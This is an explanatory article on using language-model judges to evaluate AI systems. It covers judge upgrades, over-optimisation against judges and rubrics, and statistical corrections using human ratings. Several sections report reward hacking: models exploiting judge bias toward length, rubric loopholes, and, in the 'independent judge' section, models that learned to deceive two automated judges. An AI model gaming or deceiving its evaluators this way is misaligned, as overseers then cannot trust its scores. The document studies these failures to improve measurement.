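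Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judge upgrades on fixed responses, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judge or its set-up. They compared verdicts from four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model with reference labels on four datasets. Of 18 tests between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant change after correction for multiple testing. Both compared the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, with the next, with 4 billion. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smaller model to 61.7% with the larger.

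None of the MiniMax upgrades changed accuracy significantly, but switching versions could still distort a record of progress. If only the old judge is right on 50 items and only the new judge is right on 50 others, 100 verdicts change while accuracy stays the same. Those changes could favour one system over another. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on single items, not rankings of systems, so their results do not rule this out.

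In bias tests, adding meaningless padding to a response misled the smallest Qwen3 judge in 54.7% of cases, but the MiniMax judges in only about 13%. A developer who switched to a judge less easily misled by padding would see a long-winded system's scores fall relative to a concise one's, even if neither system had changed.

The simplest protection is to keep the old outputs and have the new judge score them too. METR (2026) applied the same principle in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models after it changed the tasks and software behind the estimates. The estimates changed somewhat. If rescoring is impossible, the alternative is to report the new scores as a separate series. Cognition's public leaderboard has moved to FrontierCode 2.0, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the two versions separately.

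Rescoring a few old outputs and adding the average difference to all the old scores takes less effort, but it works only if the two judges differ by the same amount for every system. It would fail for the long-winded system above, whose scores drop more than the concise system's.

### When human standards move

Human reviewers can change their standards too. METR warns that maintainers may judge code differently as AI agents write and review more of it. This is a small problem within METR's study, because the same four people reviewed patches from all five models, in mixed batches. METR also found no sign that the reviewers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more solutions to the same issue.

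In records of real projects, both the difficulty of the work and reviewers' standards can change over time. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 proposed changes that coding agents had submitted to popular Python projects. They divided the period between each project's first and last agent-written change into four equal parts and found that acceptance rates stayed relatively stable across them. The agents may not have improved, or they may have improved while reviewers became stricter or developers gave them harder work.

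The projects accepted 77% of these changes, compared with about 23% in METR's study before normalisation. Part of the difference is probably because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them. The acceptance rate also varied from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI Codex, so the overall rate could change if people switched agents, even if no agent improved and no reviewer changed standards.

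Evaluators can detect a change in maintainers' standards by regularly including comparable human-written patches among those they review, as METR did once. Suppose maintainers accept 23% of AI patches both this year and next year, but their acceptance of human patches falls from 68% to 50%. The normalised score, which is the AI acceptance rate divided by the human one, would rise from 34% to 46%, an improvement that the raw AI acceptance rate doesn't show.

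## What happens when systems are trained or chosen with the judge

Evaluators usually test a judge on existing systems, but developers then use it to decide what to build next. They may keep whichever version of a model scores highest, or train a model directly on the judge's scores. Both practices favour outputs that the judge overrates. A judge that ranked the old systems accurately may therefore rank the new ones inaccurately, as Clarke and Dietz found when search systems reused the judge's labels.

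### How selection inflates scores

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model. The versions' true mean scores and the judge's offsets each have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the offsets are independent of quality. The version with the highest judge score will probably be both better than average and overrated. If both are normally distributed, the winner will on average appear 7.9 points better than a typical version but will be only 4.0 points better.

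Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If X is an output's human value and Z is the judge's independent error, then

expected human gain = gain in judge score × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

In the example, both variances are 9, so half of the apparent gain is real. Such errors make a developer too optimistic, but they don't reverse the trend, because a higher judge score still means a higher expected human score.

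For human ratings to fall as judge scores rise, the judge's errors must grow with its scores. Suppose people prefer longer answers, but only up to 300 words. A judge that rewards length will agree with people about models whose answers are shorter than that. Training on the judge's scores will push answers past 300 words, and human ratings will then fall while judge scores keep rising.

Researchers call this proxy over-optimisation, where the proxy is the score that stands in for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which a higher proxy score means a lower true score. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

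*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true score plus a bias plus noise, and attributes the problem to a bias that grows during training. This is a differential bias that favours later stages of training.

### The rise and fall of the reference score

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to act as the judges.

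The researchers optimised against these judges in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

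The reference model's score, R, starts at 0 and followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and, with natural logarithms, at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches a reference score of 0.83 with 10 answers and its maximum of 1.0 with about 150. The score then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, even though the judge always gives a higher score to the answer picked from the larger set.

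In the experiments, the judge's score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. The reference score rose more slowly from the start, then peaked and declined. The judge's score therefore overstated the improvement even while the two scores were moving in the same direction, and after the peak it kept rising as the reference score fell.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reference scores could rise higher with larger judges and with judges trained on more comparisons. Penalizing the trained model for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the reference score at a given distance from the original. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

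*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. Neither study shows where human ratings would peak, because people may object to faults that the reference model misses.

### AlpacaFarm: the ranking carried over, the models did not

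People did rate the results of an experiment in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). AlpacaFarm is a simulator for developing training methods without paying for human feedback. Its judge is a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several OpenAI models and prompts, which choose the better of two answers. A system's score is the share of 805 instructions on which its answer beats one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Crowdworkers made the same kind of comparison.

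| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | +9.2 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | +8.5 |
| PPO* | 46.8% | 55.1% | −8.3 |
| Best-of-1024* | 45.0% | 50.7% | −5.7 |
| Expert iteration* | 41.9% | 45.7% | −3.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% | −1.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% | −7.6 |
| Binary FeedME* | 36.6% | 37.9% | −1.3 |
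| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | −8.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% | +4.8 |

The four methods marked with an asterisk learn from feedback, and all start from the LLaMA model tuned on 10,000 examples. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Expert iteration trains the model on its own best-of-n answers, and Binary FeedME trains it on the preferred answer from each pair.

The differences between simulated and human win rates range from −8.3 to +9.2 points, but only two of the 45 pairs of systems are ranked in the opposite order. People ranked PPO above ChatGPT and the model tuned on 10,000 examples above the one tuned on 52,000, while the simulated annotators reversed both pairs. Kendall's tau is 0.91 and Spearman's rho is 0.98. The rankings agree closely despite such large differences partly because the human win rates are widely spread, from 6.5% to 69.8%.

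For the four methods with an asterisk, the two columns also describe different models, one trained on simulated feedback and the other on human feedback. Those rows therefore test whether a whole experiment gives the same result in simulation as with people. The four methods ranked in the same order, and PPO's gain over its starting point was similar, at 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Binary FeedME made almost no difference in simulation but lowered the human win rate by 6.4 points.

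With human feedback, win rates rose and then fell as training pushed the models towards higher reward-model scores. The simulated pool reproduced this pattern after Dubois and colleagues reversed a random 25% of its training verdicts. A single GPT-4 judge showed no decline, and it made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, contrary to the human result.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than the noisy pool did, so choosing a simulator by item-level agreement would have led to the wrong one. The pool's level of inconsistency was closer to that of people. A single verdict differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent verdicts produce a worse reward model, which leaves more errors for training to exploit.

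The pool was nevertheless a poor source of feedback for a model that people would use. The table below gives human win rates for models from the same starting point.

| Feedback used to train the model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| PPO with the noisy pool | 43% |
| PPO with a single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| PPO with people | 55% |

The pool correctly ranked PPO first among the four methods. But crowdworkers rated the PPO model trained on the pool's feedback no better than its starting point, even though PPO had gained about 10 points in the simulated evaluation. A researcher could use the pool to choose a training method, then collect human feedback and run that method again rather than release the model trained in simulation.

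### Length bias and AlpacaEval

Training in AlpacaFarm made answers longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and picking the best of 16 raised the average to 570. The crowdworkers and the simulated annotators both preferred longer answers, so this bias caused little disagreement between them.

The judge's preference for longer answers became a problem when AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that grew out of the simulator, gave developers a reason to pursue high scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a developer could gain from length alone by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

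The leaderboard had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena at the time. That correlation was calculated for models as their developers had released them, so it does not show that one sentence in a prompt can move a score by 41 points.

To correct the scores, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and how much longer the answer is than the baseline's. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated each win rate. The range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this rise is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

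Models that wrote short answers rose the most in the ranking. One version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while several open models tuned on preference data fell eight. Developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, which would explain these shifts, but they could have lengthened answers for other reasons.

The correction is only partial. After it, the same version of GPT-4 still gained 12.2 points by being detailed instead of concise, down from 13.8. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, since detail can make an answer more useful.

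Correcting for length also leaves a judge's other biases in place. When *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to training, over-optimisation continued and may have worsened. Giving the same answer to every question has also earned high scores on leaderboards whose makers had used rank correlation to validate them.

### Training against rubrics

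Recent experiments often use a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and reward a model for each criterion a judge marks as met. The three experiments below, all from 2026, compare the training judge with stronger language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about human ratings.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They compared the judge's decisions with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

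| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The fairly high agreement of 82.9% was measured on answers that had not yet been optimised. By the end of medical training, about two-thirds of the new credits GPT-4o-mini gave were for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. Many of these criteria had several parts, and the judge had accepted an answer that covered only one.

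The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was the most effective safeguard in this experiment. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training. Each setting had only one training run, although two larger models trained with GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions showed the same pattern of exploitation.

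A better judge could not fix flaws in the rubric. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

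The rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% was on errors or padding it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, since they did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

### Dropping criteria and stopping early

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper safeguard, which leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single criterion offers a reliable reward. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

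Without the safeguard, the two judges' scores for Qwen3-8B on medical questions rose together until about step 240, when Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%. A fixed offset in either judge could not explain this divergence.

Leaving out half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Across three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, late scores improved in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

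Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half of the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16.4 points on science after its peak. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score about 10 points higher than the late average with dropout. But a developer can find the peak only with an independent judge, and Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The training score does not reveal the peak, since it was above 94% late in training for the 8-billion-parameter model in both subjects, with or without dropout.

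Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge during training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is hidden. This drop shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal can show when learning has stalled, but it can't detect a flaw in the rubric, because the model is learning to satisfy that rubric.

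### When the independent judge is fooled too

An independent judge is a useful check only if training has not also taught the system to exploit that judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Only some of these smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score.

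Reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed similarly with the reference on a fixed set of test answers, but they had very different effects in training. Models trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of reference scores rising and then falling. Models trained with reasoning judges earned very high reference scores, which at first looks like a success.

Liu and colleagues then examined the answers and found that some of these models had learned to deceive the reference judge. The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 does the judging. A model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger systems. Both deceived judges are OpenAI models, so a judge from another company might have detected the deception. Comparing the two judges' scores would not have exposed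 the problem, because both were high.

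## Correcting a judge with a small set of human ratings

The models that deceived two automated judges at once might not have deceived people, so human ratings of a small random sample of their answers could have exposed the problem. An evaluator can also use such a sample to measure how far the judge's scores are from human ones, and then correct the judge's scores instead of accepting the wrong levels and relying on the trend.

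### Inverting the error formula

For pass/fail verdicts, solving the earlier error formula for the human pass rate gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where q is the judge's pass rate, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To use it, an evaluator estimates Se and Sp from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded.

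In the five-system example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 54% of system 3's answers. The correction gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6, or 40%, which matches the human pass rate. The judge grades system 4 leniently and passes 70% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the same error rates gives 67%, but people pass only 50%. Using the judge's actual specificity for system 4, which is 0.5, gives the correct 50%.

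Correcting every system's score with the same error rates can't fix a wrong ranking either. The correction is then an increasing linear function of the judge's score, so it keeps the judge's order and divides every gap by Se + Sp − 1. System 4's false lead over system 5 grows from 4 points to almost 7.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark whose answer key supplied the true labels. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

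| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The error already pointed in the wrong direction, and the shared correction more than doubled it. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful, because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which was close to zero for Gemma.

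In the mathematics result, the difference in Se + Sp − 1 between the two models was not statistically significant, so an evaluator might have considered it safe to use the same error rates for both. Yet shared rates produced a significant lead for the wrong model. Fiedler therefore treats a non-significant difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a more flexible approach that allows the judge's error rates to vary between kinds of output.

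Estimating separate error rates takes many labels. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers from system 3, and the judge grades an unlimited number of others. The corrected pass rate is then 40%, plus or minus about 10 points. If people instead graded 200 random answers and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points.

Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and when both are 0.9, the judge helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge. The correction helps more if an evaluator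 can reuse one calibration set for many systems, but this requires the judge to have the same error rates on all of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study with many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to the gap between two systems:

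estimated human gap = judge's gap on the unlabelled items + average of (human gap − judge's gap) on the labelled items

Suppose the judge scores system A 6 points higher than system B on 5,000 items. On another 200 items, which people have also rated, the judge scores A 5 points higher, but people score it only 1 point higher. The judge's gap is 4 points too large on those 200 items, so the corrected estimate of A's lead is 6 − 4 = 2 points.

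The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_j²/N)

where s_d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge differences on the n labelled items, and s_j is the standard deviation of the judge's gaps on the N unlabelled ones. If s_d is 20 points and s_j is 30, the interval runs from about −0.9 to +4.9, so A's lead could be zero. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled items, and more judge verdicts would hardly reduce it. Using only the human ratings, with a standard deviation of 30, would give +1 with a wider interval, from −3.2 to +5.2.

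The estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, if the human-rated items are randomly sampled from the same population as the rest. If people rate only the answers that users complained about, the 4-point correction reflects the judge's error on those answers and may be wrong for the others. People must also rate answers from both systems, so each new system needs new human ratings. Similarly, error rates measured before a model trains on the judge's scores may not hold afterwards, because training can change the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

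Lee and colleagues show that a change in the human pass rate between the labelled and new answers biases prediction-powered inference but not the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose people pass 40% of the labelled answers, which come from an older set of questions, but would pass 60% of the new answers. If its error rates are the same on both sets, the five-system judge overstates the first figure by 14 points and the second by 6. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 14 points from the judge's new score of 66% and report 52%, while Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 60%. Prediction-powered inference does better for system 4, where the judge's specificity is unusual. With labels from that system, it gives the correct 50%, while Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates gives 67%.

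A later version of prediction-powered inference, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's scores are uninformative, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human ratings. With the ideal weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from human ratings alone. But the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the labelled items, and Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test could then give too many false positives in small samples. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the gaps to see what chance would produce, was more reliable.

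Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets in which people had rated every translation, so the true gaps were known. They repeatedly hid most of the human ratings and tried to recover the gaps. With GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. When people rated different sentences for each system instead of the same ones, the variance of the corrected gap rose by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

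The correction worked less well in Fiedler's biology test. PPI++ identified the right leader, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 13.3 to 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Three of the four intervals did not contain the true value. All four estimates compare the same two models on the same subject, so the misses are not independent. With such an uninformative judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

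### Which judges save the most labels

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation r, across items, between the judge's gap and the human gap. If judge verdicts are plentiful, they can predict a share r² of the variation in the human gaps. The evaluator then needs human ratings only to average out the rest, which reduces the labels needed for the same precision by a share of about r². That is about 9% when r is 0.3 and 49% when r is 0.7.

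A judge whose ranking of systems correlates highly with the human ranking won't necessarily save many human labels. If its verdicts are very noisy, it may still rank the systems perfectly because the noise averages out over thousands of items, but it will save few labels. A judge with differential bias, such as one that adds 10 points to every answer from one system, may rank the systems wrongly and still save many labels, because subtracting the average error removes those 10 points.

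Gao and colleagues propose choosing a metric by its average r² over all pairs of systems. When they ranked translation metrics this way, the order differed substantially from the ranking by system-level agreement and was closer to the rankings by item-level measures. A negative correlation also reduces the number of human labels needed, because the correction can give the judge a negative weight. The evidence comes only from translation, so it is uncertain how many labels the method would save on other tasks.

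### The limit when judges are no better than the systems

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this saving for new models that may be better than any available judge. These can be the models for which correction is most needed. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and two newer models get all of those right plus some others, for totals of 85% and 95%. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the newer models are marked wrong on every question that they get right and the judge gets wrong. The weaker model then scores 95% and the stronger one 85%, which reverses their ranking.

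The proof has two steps. First, for pass/fail scores, an unbiased correction can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is now the correlation between the judge's and human verdicts on one system's answers. Second, if the judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are right, r² is at most 0.5. The multiplier is therefore at most 2, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

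Even an accurate judge helps little. Suppose, for example, that 90% of a system's answers are good and 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct. In the best case, the judge fails every bad answer, and its only mistakes are failing good ones. Half of the answers it fails are then good, and r² is only 0.44. If its mistakes are evenly split between good and bad answers, r² falls to 0.20.

Dorner and colleagues compared this limit with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench. The possible multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far lower. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, but a newer judge can exceed the limit only if it is more accurate at judging than the evaluated system is at the task.

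That condition can hold where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the theoretical limit rises from 2 to 4. The theorem also assumes that evaluators choose the labelled items uniformly at random. Sampling separately from different kinds of question may save somewhat more, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely more than doubled the effective sample size on the strongest models. The theorem covers a single system's score, so it does not directly limit the saving when evaluators estimate the gap between two systems from human ratings of their answers to the same items.

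### Corrections for experiments and for single scores

Social scientists need a similar correction when they use a model's labels in a regression, for example to test whether one group's posts contain more hate speech than another's. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated such a study with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 40% of the time.

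Their method, design-based supervised learning, has experts label a sample of the documents. It then trains a model to predict the expert label from the automated label and other information about the document. A document that no expert has read keeps its predicted label. For the rest,

corrected label = predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) / π

where π is the probability of choosing that document for expert labelling. If experts label a random 100 of 10,000 documents, π is 0.01. A document with a predicted label of 0.8 that the expert labels 0 gets a corrected label of −79.2. That number is meaningless for one document, but it makes the average right, because each expert label stands in for about 100 documents. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels.

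Researchers can sample some documents at higher rates than others, as long as every document has a known chance above zero of being chosen. For example, they could label 10% of the long answers and 1% of the short ones, and dividing by π would correct for the imbalance. Egami and colleagues report low bias and reliable confidence intervals across 18 datasets. The method treats expert labels as correct, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses noisy ones.

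Correcting averages doesn't tell an evaluator which single scores are wrong or why. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the judge's underlying score for an answer as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the answer

Fitting the model to a small set of human ratings shows which features, such as length, sentiment or formatting, move the judge's score away from the human one, with a significance test for each. The evaluator can then remove those effects. AlpacaEval's length correction, by contrast, removes the effect of length even where people share the judge's preference for longer answers.

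Maia Polo and colleagues report that the correction improved agreement with human ratings for six judges on two benchmarks. But it depends on its model being roughly right, and it can't remove a bias towards a feature the model omits. An evaluator can combine the benefits of both methods by using the adjusted scores as the judge in prediction-powered inference. The human labels used to estimate the remaining error must then be different from those used to fit the model.

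### Reporting corrected scores

Fiedler recommends that reports state whether scores are raw or corrected, which method was used, and whether the compared systems shared calibration labels. Reports should give the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) with confidence intervals and, for comparisons, the difference in Se + Sp − 1 between systems. They should also state which sources of uncertainty each interval covers. Lee and colleagues' interval covers uncertainty from both the judge's test set and the calibration set. If the judge is poor or its accuracy differs greatly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction with the most favourable result.

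For a release decision, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects the threshold instead of the score. Suppose a developer will accept at most 10% bad answers, and the judge rejects 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. The judge would then reject 16% of the answers from a system exactly at the limit (0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%). The developer should therefore compare the judge's rejection rate with 16%, allowing for uncertainty in the 70% and 10% estimates.

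### The cost of correction and of a trend check

| Method | Human ratings for a new system | What has to hold | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend check on past systems | None | The judge treats the new system like the old ones | A likely order |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | None | Sensitivity and specificity stay the same | Pass rates, with the judge's order unchanged |
| Prediction-powered inference | A new random sample | The labelled items represent the rest | A gap and its confidence interval |

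A trend check needs fewer verdicts when the judge is good. Han and Kim's two best judges needed only 25 verdicts for almost every pair, but their weakest was unreliable on most pairs even with the largest samples. A developer who hasn't tested a judge on similar systems can't know whether it is a strong or weak one.

Correction protects against a bad judge, but detecting a small gap still takes many human ratings. If the human-rated gap between two systems has a standard deviation of 30 points across items, a study needs about 1,760 items rated for both systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap. A judge with an item-level correlation of 0.7 reduces that to about 900. For a 10-point gap, the study needs 71 items without the judge and 36 with it. A few dozen ratings may therefore be enough to check a large reported improvement, while choosing between two nearly equal versions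 can require hundreds even with a good judge.

The ratings are also useful after the decision, because each corrected comparison gives the developer another pair of gaps, one from the judge and one from people. The developer can use these pairs to test whether the judge can be trusted alone on similar changes.
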